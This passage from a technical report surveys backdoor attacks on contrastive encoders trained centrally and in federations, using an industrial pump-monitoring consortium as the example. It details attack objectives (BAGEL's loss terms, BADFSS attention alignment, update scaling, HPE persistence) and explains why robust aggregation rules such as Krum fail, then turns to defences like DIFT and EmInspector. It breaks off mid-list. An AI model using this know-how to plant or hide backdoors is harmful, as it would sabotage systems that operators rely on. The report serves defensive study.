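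They explain the effect with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of an image with the trigger is a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the clean image, $f(r)$ is that of the trigger, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's share. If a plus sign marks the second altered copy, the similarity that training increases is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]$$

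The last term measures how similar the trigger is to the image, so increasing the total also ties the trigger to the image's class. Its weight, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is 0.25 when the trigger and the image contribute equally, but only 0.09 when the trigger's share is 10% or 90%. A trigger can therefore be too strong as well as too weak. When Li and colleagues strengthened the trigger, attack success rose to 100% and then fell to zero, whereas in a supervised model it stayed near 100%.

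Recolouring also weakens triggers that resemble colour changes. Training programs randomly change colours so that the encoder learns to ignore such changes, and it then ignores the trigger too. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an ideal encoder that gives identical embeddings to all altered copies of an input. If the trigger is one of the alterations used in training, adding it does not change that encoder's embedding, so it cannot activate a backdoor.

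By the same reasoning, a trigger that only makes a vibration recording louder should fail against an encoder trained on rescaled and shuffled recordings, as in Dai and colleagues' design. A steady hum might work because it would still be present in every segment after shuffling. This is an inference from work on images. Kuniyilh and Machacy expect attacks on sensor data to need triggers designed for it.

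A company could protect itself by changing how it makes the copies, but this reduces accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested several such changes against CorruptEncoder.

| How the program alters copies | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, recolouring and other changes | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Cropping only | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Everything except cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
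| All changes, with both crops close together | 56.3% | 0.9% |

The last option works because two neighbouring crops usually show the same things, so the dog and the trigger rarely end up in separate crops. It lowers accuracy by about five percentage points, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider even that loss harmful.

### Changing a trained encoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, consider two attackers who change the encoder itself: a dishonest supplier, and someone who downloads a clean encoder, adds a backdoor and publishes the result. Either one needs a collection of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the chosen class. The attacker then adjusts the encoder's weights to meet three conditions:

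1. Images with the trigger get embeddings similar to those of the chosen class.
2. Pictures of the chosen class keep roughly the embeddings they had before, so that a classifier still recognises them.
3. Ordinary images also keep their old embeddings, so that clean accuracy barely changes.

In data poisoning, the attacker relies on someone else's training to produce the backdoor, whereas BadEncoder trains it into the encoder directly. The attack also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI, and accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by less than one percentage point. A company that trains its own encoder and stores it safely is not exposed to this attack, but a dishonest participant in federated training could attempt something similar.

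BadEncoder's trigger was a visible patch. In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the trigger almost invisible in an attack called INACTIVE. They first tried invisible triggers developed for supervised models, but these worked less well because they resembled the recolouring used in training. INACTIVE therefore searches for a colour change that differs as much as possible from the alterations used in training but keeps the image close to the original. The attacker has to know which alterations the training program used. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that INACTIVE evades several detectors, including DECREE, which inspects finished encoders.

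### How often the attacks succeed

| Attack | Method | Share of data poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, 2021 | Trigger on images with misleading captions | 0.01% | 50% |
| Saha and colleagues, 2021 | Square on images of the chosen class | 0.5% | About 9% to 29% |
| PoisonedEncoder, 2022 | Image with trigger joined to one of the chosen class | 1% | 96.5% |
| CorruptEncoder, 2022 | Object and trigger pasted on a background | 0.5% | 72.1% to 96.2% |
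| CTRL, 2023 | Faint pattern on images of the chosen class | 1% | 20.4% to 85.3% |
| BadEncoder, 2021 | Changed weights, visible trigger | None | 99% in one test |
| INACTIVE, 2025 | Changed weights, invisible trigger | None | 99.1% on average |

The attacks' success rates depend heavily on the test. CTRL reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10 but no more than 39.2% on the 100-class ImageNet subset. It can reach 99% on CIFAR-10 if the attacker uses a stronger trigger on the finished model than in the training data. PoisonedEncoder's 96.5% comes from a single combination of datasets and one target class. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran PoisonedEncoder on four other tasks, it succeeded 44.4% to 76.7% of the time. Li and colleagues measured its success rate at chance level, but they used the version that targets individual images, which was not designed to respond to a trigger.

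Lower poisoning rates also reduce success. Saha and colleagues' attack had almost no effect at 0.05%, and CTRL had only a 12% success rate on CIFAR-100 with 0.1% of the images poisoned. Carlini and Terzis's attack worked at a far lower rate, but their training data included captions. Falsifying the data from one pump in a thousand may not be enough to poison an encoder trained on unlabelled sensor data.

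### What the owner of a central dataset can do

The owner can search the data for poisoned examples, remove them and train again. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version of this defense against PoisonedEncoder. They deleted duplicates, sorted the remaining images into 100 clusters by their pixels and removed the four tightest clusters. This stopped the basic attack, which reuses the same few images, but missed nearly all the poisoned images when the attacker randomly cropped the source images before joining them.

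Detectors designed for labelled data can also miss many poisoned images. Li and colleagues tested one called SCAn, set to allow false alarms on 0.5% of clean images. It detected 97% of the images with a patch trigger in a supervised attack, but only 28% of those with CTRL's trigger.

*DIFT* is a recent defence that searches for poisoned examples during training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, start from the observation that poisoned examples share a trigger, so their embeddings crowd together. The method has five steps:

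1. After each pass through the data, DIFT computes the embedding of every training example and measures the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The examples with the shortest distances become suspects.
2. It compares the suspects with ten clean examples of each class. A genuine image is usually close to the examples of some class, so DIFT keeps only the suspects that are far from all of them.
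3. It repeats the search after further passes and keeps the suspects that turn up every time, until the list stops changing.
4. It adds other training examples with similar embeddings, to catch poisoned ones that the strict search missed.
5. It trains the encoder briefly to push the suspects' embeddings apart, then finishes normal training without them.

Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT against CTRL with 1% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, another contrastive method, attack success fell from 99.0% to 2.0%, while clean accuracy went from 87.4% to 87.0%. An earlier method that filtered the data by density and retrained the encoder left attack success at 47.4%. Without the brief training in step five, DIFT left it at 86.4%. Across nine combinations of dataset and training method, DIFT reduced attack success to between 0% and 5.3%. On the ImageNet subset, it lowered accuracy by three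 to four percentage points.

These results do not show how well DIFT handles an attacker who adapts to it. In the training data, Zhu and colleagues used a trigger twice as strong as in the original CTRL experiments. That may have made the poisoned examples easier to separate from clean ones, and an attacker could choose a weaker trigger or poison fewer examples. DIFT also does not address backdoors added after training, as in BadEncoder.

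To run DIFT, the owner needs access to every training example, control over the training process and ten trustworthy examples of each class. A pump operator would therefore need ten verified recordings of each condition that matters, which may be hard to obtain for rare faults.

Other defences do not search for poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues trained 100 encoders on random samples of 500 images each, built a classifier on each encoder and had the classifiers vote. A few poisoned images could not change the result, and attack success fell to zero. But accuracy fell from about 71% to 43% because each encoder had so little data. Saha and colleagues instead used distillation, training a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean images only. These images do not contain the trigger, so the new encoder has little chance to learn the backdoor. With a clean set a quarter of the size of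 the original data, errors caused by the trigger fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a clean set 5% of the size of the original data, accuracy fell to 32.1%.

A coordinator with enough clean recordings of its own could try distillation without seeing anyone else's data. Other checks require the training data itself. Each plant in a federation could run them on its own recordings, but a dishonest plant could skip them or lie about the results. The owner of a central dataset can:

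- delete duplicate and near-duplicate recordings from all sites
- cluster the raw recordings and examine unusually tight groups
- compute the embedding of every training example and look for dense groups, as DIFT does
- compare suspicious recordings with verified ones of the same condition
- train several encoders on random samples of the whole dataset and compare their results
- trace suspicious recordings to their source, remove them and retrain the encoder.

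## What can a malicious participant do that a data poisoner cannot?

A contractor who attaches a humming device to a pump can only supply false recordings and wait for the plant's own training program to learn from them. A dishonest company, or an intruder who has taken over its gateway, runs the training program itself. This malicious participant has four advantages over the contractor:

- It chooses its own training objective. CorruptEncoder works only if two random crops land in the right places, but a participant can directly train its encoder to give recordings with the hum the same embeddings as recordings of healthy pumps.
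- It receives the shared encoder every round, so it can check whether the backdoor is working and adjust the attack.
- It can act repeatedly, and restore in one round whatever the previous round removed.
- It submits numbers instead of data. It can enlarge them, shrink them or change only a few of them, and it never has to show anyone a recording that contains the trigger.

The main obstacle is the averaging step, because the coordinator mixes the malicious encoder with honest ones.

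### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

A toy model shows how this works. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Let $b$ be the strength of the backdoor in the shared encoder, from 0 (the trigger does nothing) to 1 (the trigger works fully). Each round, the attacker trains its own copy to full strength. The honest participants start from the shared encoder, which already contains some of the backdoor, and their training erases a fraction $r$ of it. If the attacker's weight in the average is $p$, the next shared encoder has strength

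$$b_{\text{next}} = p + (1-p)(1-r)\,b$$

Suppose one of five equal plants is malicious, so $p$ is 0.2, and honest training erases 5% per round. The strength is 0.20 after one round, 0.35 after two and 0.78 after ten. It levels off when the attacker adds as much as the others remove, which happens at

$$b = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-r)}$$

| Attacker's weight | Example | Strength at which the backdoor settles | Strength 20 rounds after the attacker stops |
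|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One of five companies, with an inflated count of recordings | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | One of five equal companies | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | One of ten equal companies | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | One of 100 equal companies | 0.17 | 0.06 |

A backdoor can become much stronger than the attacker's share of the average because honest participants largely preserve it. Their recordings don't contain the trigger, so their training does little to correct how the encoder responds to it. But the attacker has to keep participating, because once it stops, $p$ is zero and the backdoor loses 5% of its remaining strength every round.

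The model is greatly simplified, and the weights of a real neural network do not combine this neatly. A downstream classifier also turns a gradual shift in an embedding into a sudden change of class, so a strength of 0.69 does not mean that the trigger works 69% of the time.

### BAGEL: a training objective for the attacker

The attack that Huang and colleagues call BAGEL shows what a participant can do with its own objective. The attacker guesses a class that some future downstream model will use, such as "truck", and finds a picture of it, the reference image. Each round, it retrains the encoder it has just received. Write $f$ for the received encoder, $\tilde f$ for the attacker's version, $x$ for an ordinary image, $x \oplus e$ for the same image with the trigger, and $a$ for the reference image. The attacker minimises the sum of three terms, each averaged over its images:

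$$L_1 = -\text{sim}\big(\tilde f(x \oplus e),\, \tilde f(a)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\text{sim}\big(f(a),\, \tilde f(a)\big)$$

$$L_3 = -\text{sim}\big(f(x),\, \tilde f(x)\big)$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity. The three terms match BadEncoder's three conditions, in the same order. The first moves any image with the trigger towards the truck, and the other two keep the truck and ordinary images where the shared encoder puts them.

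The sum cannot fall below −3, because no similarity exceeds 1. At the start of a round the two encoders are identical, so the second and third terms are both −1. If images with the trigger have a similarity of 0.2 to the truck, the sum is −2.2. Training might raise that similarity to 0.95 while the other two fall to 0.98, for a sum of −2.91. The attacker's encoder would then have a working backdoor and still encode ordinary images almost exactly as the shared encoder does.

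A BadEncoder attacker modifies a finished encoder, whereas a BAGEL attacker compares its own version with the latest shared encoder every round, so it keeps up with the honest participants' progress. At a plant, $x$ would be any vibration recording, $e$ the hum, and $a$ one recording of a healthy pump.

Huang and colleagues started from an encoder that honest participants had trained for 200 rounds. Three attackers then took part in every round alongside seven honest participants, whom the coordinator picked at random. The attackers made ten passes through their data per round, compared with one for the honest participants. In one version, all three attackers targeted the same three classes, with each class belonging to a different downstream task. In the other, each attacker targeted one of those classes.

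| Downstream task | Success without an attack | Shared targets | One target per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 30.87% | 78.49% | 90.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.58% | 93.28% | 96.05% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 18.01% | 95.54% | 95.77% |

These figures are for evenly divided data. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and fell by about four points on SVHN. The backdoor was slightly less reliable with uneven data, where the attacks succeeded 75% to 95% of the time. Uneven data may still help an attacker hide, as the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggests.

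The last column is the most relevant to a small consortium. In each case there, a single participant with a tenth of the weight planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker had the advantage of taking part in every round and training ten times as long as anyone else. However, a company can train for as long as it likes, and in most company federations it would also take part in every round.

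The attack's success also depended on the attackers' data. Huang and colleagues gave the honest participants CIFAR-10 images and the attackers images from other collections. With shared targets, success on CIFAR-10 was 46.73% when the attackers trained on a collection of animal pictures, 52.22% with STL-10 (photographs in ten classes similar to CIFAR-10's) and 92.17% with a shrunken version of ImageNet. Huang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is large enough to contain pictures similar to the honest participants'. The choice of data made much less difference on the other two tasks, where success ranged from 86% to 95%.

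A fake participant with no pump recordings of its own might therefore struggle to plant a backdoor, whereas an intruder at a real plant's gateway would already have suitable recordings.

### BADFSS: making the backdoor survive the average

BAGEL keeps the attacker's embeddings close to those of the shared encoder. *BADFSS* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also matches how the encoder works internally. Its experiments used a single attacker among five participants.

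As in Saha and colleagues' central attack, the attacker puts its trigger on images of one class, but it also controls how those images are processed for training. It changes the program so that the trigger appears in only one of the two altered copies of each image. It also privately labels some of its images by class and treats all images in a class as positive pairs, which ties the trigger more closely to the chosen class.

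The attacker then adds a step called attention alignment. An attention map shows which parts of an image produce the strongest response inside the encoder. For clean images, the attacker trains its encoder to match the shared encoder's attention maps. For images with the trigger, it trains its encoder to match the maps of a frozen copy of the backdoored encoder, so that the alignment does not erase the backdoor.

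On CIFAR-10, with a downstream classifier trained on labels for 10% of the images, BADFSS succeeded 96.05% of the time, compared with 32% to 60% for attacks carried over from central training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also added attention alignment to those older attacks.

| Attack | Success without attention alignment | Success with attention alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' attack | 31.51% | 37.54% |
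| PoisonedEncoder | 42.37% | 60.49% |
| CorruptEncoder | 49.23% | 77.15% |
| BadEncoder | 60.35% | 78.91% |
| BADFSS | 78.12% | 96.05% |

Alignment accounts for about half of the gap between BADFSS and BadEncoder. The rest comes from the way BADFSS trains the backdoor. Alignment also helped preserve clean accuracy. Accuracy was 81.01% without an attack and 80.45% with BADFSS, but fell to 73.96% when alignment was removed from BADFSS. BadEncoder lowered it to 70.52%, a drop that a coordinator with a few labelled images would probably notice.

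Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried four attacks designed for labelled federated learning, which reduced accuracy even more, to between 55% and 62%. Accuracy fell because a network trained to predict labels does not average well with encoders trained without them. An attacker therefore cannot simply reuse the best-known federated attacks against a contrastive encoder.

BADFSS still worked in larger federations. With 80 participants, one of them malicious, it succeeded 92.24% of the time. But only eight of the 80 took part in each round, and the attacker was always among them, so its weight in each round was 12.5% rather than 1.25%.

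### How many attackers does it take?

*EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of attackers. It simulated 25 participants with 2,000 images each and picked ten at random each round. In the tests below, most participants' data was uneven, and every attacker used the same trigger. The attackers trained with loss terms much like BAGEL's and put the trigger on all their images. They attacked for 30 rounds, starting when the shared encoder had almost finished training.

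| Malicious participants | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on STL-10 | Success on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.03% | 8.76% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 56.49% | 54.16% | 15.97% |
| 20% | 96.89% | 99.53% | 75.25% |
| 30% | 99.80% | 99.98% | 96.48% |
| 40% | 99.98% | 100% | 98.70% |

Clean accuracy barely moved in any of these tests. The largest drop was 1.6 percentage points.

Attack success rises far more steeply between 10% and 20% malicious participants than the toy model would predict. Random selection may be part of the reason. Ten per cent of 25 is two and a half participants, and Qian and colleagues do not explain how they rounded it. With two attackers, 35% of rounds would include no attacker, compared with 20% for three attackers and about 6% for five. The other likely reason is that the classifier switches suddenly from one class to another once an embedding has moved far enough.

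In a federation of ten companies that all take part in every round, one dishonest company is also 10% of the participants, but it never misses a round. BAGEL's single-target attackers had the same weight and also took part in every round, and their results suggest that 56% is too low an estimate for such a company.

An attack's success rate also depends on details of the set-up other than the share of attackers. With 20% of participants malicious, BadEncoder reached only 60% in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment, while Qian and colleagues' attack, which builds on BadEncoder, reached 97%. Qian and colleagues began with a nearly finished encoder and gave the attackers fully poisoned datasets.

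Attackers can start well before the encoder is nearly trained. When Qian and colleagues began the attack in round 5 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still formed, though more slowly, and accuracy on clean images kept improving. Earlier work on models trained with labelled data had suggested that an early attack would harm accuracy.

The backdoor also carried over to tasks that the training data did not cover. In a traffic-sign classifier built on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the trigger worked 98.12% of the time. A company that uses a shared encoder for a new kind of machine could inherit a backdoor in the same way if the attacker anticipated the company's task and had a reference example.

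### What if the gateway is honest and the readings are false?

Qian and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only data. Some participants received training images in which every picture of one class carried a trigger, and then trained honestly for 100 rounds. Qian and colleagues report that this had "minimal effects" and call the attack unstable.

They give two reasons. First, training links the trigger to the class only when the trigger appears in one altered copy and not the other, which the attacker cannot arrange. Second, the links that do form are weak and differ between participants, so averaging tends to cancel them.

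This result is encouraging for a plant whose contractor has tampered with a sensor, but it is narrow, because Qian and colleagues tried only one method of adding triggers, on two sets of small images. Other experiments found larger effects. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues applied three data-only attacks to federated training, and these succeeded 32% to 49% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 10%. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *HPE*, repeated two data-only attacks, CTRL and the one by Saha and colleagues. These succeeded 42% to 68% of the time when the training data was STL-10, CIFAR-100 or a 100-class ImageNet subset.

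The higher figures come from simulations with five participants, one of them poisoned. This is closer to a company consortium than Qian and colleagues' simulation, which had 25 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. A backdoor that works half the time would also be serious in a fault detector, because an attacker who can replay the hum can keep trying.

The amount of data an attacker would have to poison still gives the plants some protection. In both five-participant simulations, the attacker poisoned 1% of all the images. Falsifying one pump in a thousand would poison only 0.1% of the data, so the contractor would need to tamper with about ten pumps to match the experiments. Nobody seems to have tested whether vibration data behaves like images here. Qian and colleagues' first reason might hold for vibration too, because a steady hum survives when the program shuffles a recording,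 so both copies would contain it.

False readings are a bigger threat to detectors that learn what normal behaviour looks like. Such a detector raises an alarm at unfamiliar patterns, so an attacker only has to make the malicious pattern familiar, without linking a trigger to a class. *DÏoT* (2018) describes a federated anomaly detector for household and office devices and explains how this could happen. A compromised device forges network packets, and the honest gateway trains on them. After enough retraining, the shared model accepts the malicious traffic as benign. The design assumes that devices are clean when training begins, so the danger comes when the system later updates itself.

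Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind in 2020. According to the survey *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021), they slowly built a backdoor into a federated intrusion detector by mixing small amounts of malicious traffic into its training data.

Data poisoning can also do great damage when the training data has labels. *FedMADE* (2024) tested an intrusion detector for connected devices while attackers changed the labels on their traffic. With 35% of the devices compromised and plain averaging, the detector recognised only 23.22% of benign traffic as benign and would have raised false alarms on the rest. The finding of minimal effects therefore applies to encoders trained without labels, but many industrial "federated contrastive" systems, including FeCo, use labels.

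### Does the backdoor last after the attacker leaves?

An attacker that cannot take part in every round can try to do all its damage in one. Suppose ten participants have equal weight. The coordinator divides each update by ten before adding it to the shared encoder, so an attacker can multiply its update by ten to cancel the division and apply its full change. Researchers call this scaling, or model replacement. In the toy model, it is like giving the attacker a weight of 1 for a single round.

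In Huang and colleagues' experiments, attackers submitted malicious updates once every 100 rounds, multiplied by 100. Attack success jumped after each of these rounds, then declined gradually until the next. Scaling also makes an update unusually large, so a coordinator can limit its effect by capping update size.

An attacker can instead take part at intervals. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied how often the BADFSS attacker struck during training on CIFAR-10.

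| The attacker strikes | Success, normal updates | Success, scaled updates |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 96.05% | 96.48% |
| Every 2 rounds | 96.58% | 96.12% |
| Every 4 rounds | 87.27% | 92.91% |
| Every 8 rounds | 84.57% | 87.95% |
| Every 16 rounds | 72.84% | 85.35% |

A participant that attacks in only one round out of 16 still gets most of the benefit, so the backdoor evidently survives many honest rounds in a row. A dishonest company could therefore behave properly most of the time, leaving the coordinator little evidence against it.

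Wang, Song and colleagues measured what happens when attackers leave permanently. They compared their own attack, HPE, with Qian and colleagues' attack in a setting where one in five participants was an attacker.

| Rounds since the attacker left | Success, Qian and colleagues' attack | Success, HPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.75% | 99.41% |
| 50 | 82.92% | 98.32% |
| 100 | 58.72% | 96.13% |

Both backdoors lasted much longer than the toy model's. If success declined in proportion to strength, the older attack lost about 0.5% of its strength per round over the 100 rounds, a tenth of the 5% assumed above. Success may stay high for a while as strength falls, so the true rate could be higher. But if $r$ were 0.005, a backdoor from a participant with a weight of 0.2 would settle at a strength of 0.98 and still be at 0.89 after 20 honest rounds. The toy model's 5% rate probably makes honest training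 look more effective at removing backdoors than it is.

HPE lasts longer because the attacker alters only the weights that ordinary training changes least, which honest participants are unlikely to overwrite. The attacker finds these weights using its clean data, and also limits how far its encoder can move from the shared one. To make a few poisoned images more effective, it generates artificial embeddings that resemble theirs and uses them as extra positive pairs. Wang, Song and colleagues report strong results even with 0.2% of the data poisoned.

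A consortium that expels a dishonest member therefore cannot rely on further training to remove the backdoor from the encoder. At one round a week, 100 rounds would take almost two years, and the backdoor does not fade once the companies freeze the encoder.

### Do attackers gain by working together?

Colluding participants can all use the same trigger, or each can train on one piece of it. Researchers have widely believed that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. The idea comes from the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which four attackers each add one small bar to their images, and the four bars together form the full trigger. In the original experiments, DBA outperformed a single attacker that used the full trigger.

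Lian, Zeng and Wang argue in *SoK*, a November 2026 review, that the comparison was unfair. DBA split the trigger but also used four attackers instead of one, so it delivered more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared a split trigger with a full one used by the same attackers.

They made that comparison in 875 simulated training runs. In the main experiments, 100 participants held labelled images, the coordinator drew ten per round, and one of three attacks took place:

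- one attacker used the full trigger
- four attackers each used the full trigger
- four attackers each used one piece.

Using four attackers instead of one raised attack success in every run, by 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points on average depending on the data and model. With 14 attackers, the gain reached 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger among a fixed number of attackers changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions had equally good settings.

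Lian and colleagues also recreated DBA's original test, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate was 8.5 points higher with the split trigger than with a single attacker that attacked once, which matches the original claim. But with four attackers using the full trigger, it was 22.8 points higher. A single attacker that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so most of DBA's advantage came from the number of attacks.

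These experiments used labelled image models, not contrastive encoders. However, Qian and colleagues had already made a similar comparison for encoders, with the number of attackers held constant. At 10% malicious participants, the results were:

| Training data | One shared trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.49% | 16.59% |
| STL-10 | 54.16% | 25.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.97% | 2.16% |

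On CIFAR-10, the split trigger did hardly better than the 13% measured for an encoder without a backdoor. With 20% malicious participants, the two triggers did almost equally well, at 96.89% for the shared trigger and 95.59% for the split one. Qian and colleagues say the shared trigger works faster partly because each attacker trains on a larger pattern. Their results agree with Lian and colleagues' on the main point, since doubling the number of attackers helped far more than splitting the trigger did.

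Splitting the trigger can help in some layouts. DBA places its bars close together in one corner of the image. When Lian and colleagues moved the pieces to the four corners, the split trigger went from 9.6 points behind the full one to 16.6 points ahead, measured on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ADCA*, found that moving the pieces to the corners sharply reduced success against contrastive encoders. They attribute this to the encoder processing small regions of the image and failing to connect distant pieces. The two studies differ in whether the training data had labels and in many other ways, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results. In vibration recordings, the equivalent of separate corners might be different frequencies or different sensors.

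Splitting the trigger might also let an attacker activate the backdoor in a plant by reproducing only one piece at one sensor. In Lian and colleagues' models, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger when the attackers had split it during training, compared with 19% when they had trained on the full trigger.

Colluders can also share their models. In the ADCA attack, five attackers among 25 participants combine their encoders after each round and start the next round from the result instead of the diluted encoder that the coordinator sends. Each attacker's weight in the combination depends on how closely its encoder's internal patterns match those of the other attackers' encoders and the shared encoder. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and STL-10 as the downstream task, ADCA succeeded 96.57% of the time, compared with 63.78% for DBA.

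ADCA combines this sharing with a split trigger, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. One alone gave a success rate of 69.58% and the other alone 87.16%, but the paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues assigns these figures one way in the text and the opposite way in the table. Sharing models also requires a private channel between the attackers, which two subsidiaries of one company would have and unrelated intruders might not.

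Several of these experiments guarantee that at least one attacker takes part in every round. The BAGEL attackers and the BADFSS attacker in the larger federations took part in every round, and one ADCA test included at least one attacker per round. Lian and colleagues criticise this practice because the number of malicious updates included in the average matters more than the nominal share of attackers. They also note that 12 of the 19 studies never measured success after the attackers had stopped. Guaranteed participation makes an attack look much stronger than it would be in a large fleet with random selection, but it is realistic for a small consortium.

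## Can the coordinator detect a poisoned encoder without seeing the data?

The coordinator of the pump federation can't inspect the plants' recordings, but it can inspect the encoders they send back. At the end of a round it has five encoders, each with millions of weights, which all started the round as copies of the same shared encoder. It can compare their weights, or run test recordings through each encoder and compare the embeddings.

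Checks on the weights have mostly failed to detect poisoned contrastive encoders. EmInspector, which checks the embeddings, did very well in its inventors' tests but much worse in another group's. Both kinds of check require the coordinator to see each plant's encoder separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

### What robust aggregation looks for

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that drops or weakens suspicious updates. The best-known rules disagree about what is suspicious.

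| Rule | What counts as suspicious | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Distance from the other encoders | Keeps only the encoder closest to the rest |
| Trimmed mean | Extreme values of any single weight | Drops the highest and lowest values of each weight and averages the others |
| FLTrust | Distance from a model that the coordinator trains on its own trusted data | Gives distant encoders little or no influence |
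| FoolsGold | Participants whose updates keep resembling each other | Reduces their influence |
| Clipping with noise | Large updates | Shrinks any update above a size limit, then adds random noise |

Krum and trimmed mean are designed to catch attackers whose updates differ from those of most participants. FoolsGold is instead designed to catch a single attacker who runs many fake participants with nearly identical updates. FLTrust does not rely on the majority, but the coordinator needs clean data that resembles the plants' data.

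Suppose the five plants send back values of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.24 for one weight. The plant that sent 0.60 is honest but runs unusual pumps, and the plant that sent 0.24 is malicious. Trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, 0.20 and 0.60, and averages the rest, so it excludes the unusual plant and keeps the attacker. Krum compares whole encoders instead of single weights. If the other weights followed the same pattern, it would choose the malicious encoder, because 0.24 is closest to the other values. The attacker's encoder would then become the next shared encoder, as if the average had included no other plant.

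### Why a poisoned encoder looks ordinary

A poisoned encoder can be closer to the middle of the group than many honest ones. Honest encoders differ from one another because the participants' data differs, while the attacker trains its encoder to behave much like the shared one on ordinary inputs. Qian and colleagues also found that an attacker can plant a backdoor with extremely small changes to the weights.

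The form of the output also helps the attacker. An image classifier might produce ten numbers, one for each class, and a backdoor has to change which is largest. The encoder in Qian and colleagues' main experiments produces 512 numbers with no fixed meaning, so the coordinator has no score for a class such as "healthy" to watch.

A stricter rule would not solve the problem. *Defending the Edge*, a 2025 paper on backdoors in federated learning, identifies a central difficulty as finding measurements that expose attackers without mistaking honest differences for malice. If only one plant in a federation has ever recorded a certain fault, its encoder will probably look unusual, and a coordinator that rejects it loses what it learned about that fault, which is what the federation most needed from that plant.

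### Two defences against BAGEL

Huang and colleagues tested FoolsGold and clipping with noise against their own attack, BAGEL.

FoolsGold worked when all three attackers had the same targets. Their updates resembled each other, so the rule cut their influence, and attack success stayed low and almost constant. When each attacker had its own target, the updates differed enough to escape the penalty. Attack success rose slowly for a few rounds and then climbed to a high level. A lone dishonest company should escape the penalty even more easily, since no other attacker would be sending similar updates. FoolsGold might instead penalise two honest plants that run the same model of pump, because their updates could be similar.

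Clipping with noise worked against the rare, greatly enlarged updates, but it failed against both versions when the attackers took part in every round, because their updates were of normal size. A size limit is therefore worth having, but it does little against a consortium member that can attack in every round.

### Seven defences against a stronger test

Qian and colleagues compared more defences in the simulation they had used to test their attack, with 20% of the participants malicious. They tried Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust, FoolsGold and three others. FLAME adds noise but limits the amount so that accuracy suffers less. RFLBAT compresses each set of weights to a few numbers and looks for attackers that form a separate group. FLARE rejects models whose embeddings differ from the rest.

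The table shows attack success when all the attackers used the same trigger and most participants' data was uneven.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.03% | 8.76% | 0.75% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 96.89% | 99.53% | 75.25% |
| Krum | 100% | 100% | 99.97% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.47% | 99.31% | 97.68% |
| FLTrust | 99.51% | 99.83% | 99.33% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 100% | 86.63% |
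| FLAME | 99.40% | 92.94% | 94.30% |
| RFLBAT | 99.80% | 99.18% | 97.34% |
| FLARE | 100% | 99.81% | 100% |
| EmInspector | 17.71% | 8.78% | 0.21% |

On CIFAR-10, all seven existing defences left the attack success rate above 99%, while EmInspector cut it to within five percentage points of the rate for an unattacked encoder. Accuracy on clean images barely changed under any defence. Splitting the trigger among the attackers made little difference to how the defences ranked. Across all tests, the lowest attack success rate under any of the seven older defences was 73.10%, for FoolsGold on CIFAR-100.

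Several defences did worse than plain averaging, and on CIFAR-100 all seven did. The comparison may not be exact, because in the defence tests the attackers first trained honestly for one pass to make themselves harder to detect. But a defence that removes the wrong participants can help an attacker. Two malicious participants out of ten supply 20% of the average, and this rises to 40% if a rule drops five honest participants. Krum selects a single participant's update, so one attacker may supply the whole encoder.

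This matters in practice because Krum is what the few platforms with any listed protection against poisoning offer.

FoolsGold's 100% in Qian and colleagues' test seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' result, since the attackers in both tests shared a target. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues' attackers took part in every round, which gave FoolsGold a complete history to compare. Qian and colleagues' participants joined at random, and the honest participants' data was more uneven. Neither paper tests this explanation.

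### How EmInspector works

EmInspector reverses FLARE's assumption. It rejects encoders whose embeddings agree too much with everyone else's. The coordinator needs a small set of test inputs, which can be unlabelled and do not have to contain the trigger. Each round, it follows these steps:

1. It runs one test input through every submitted encoder and collects the embeddings.
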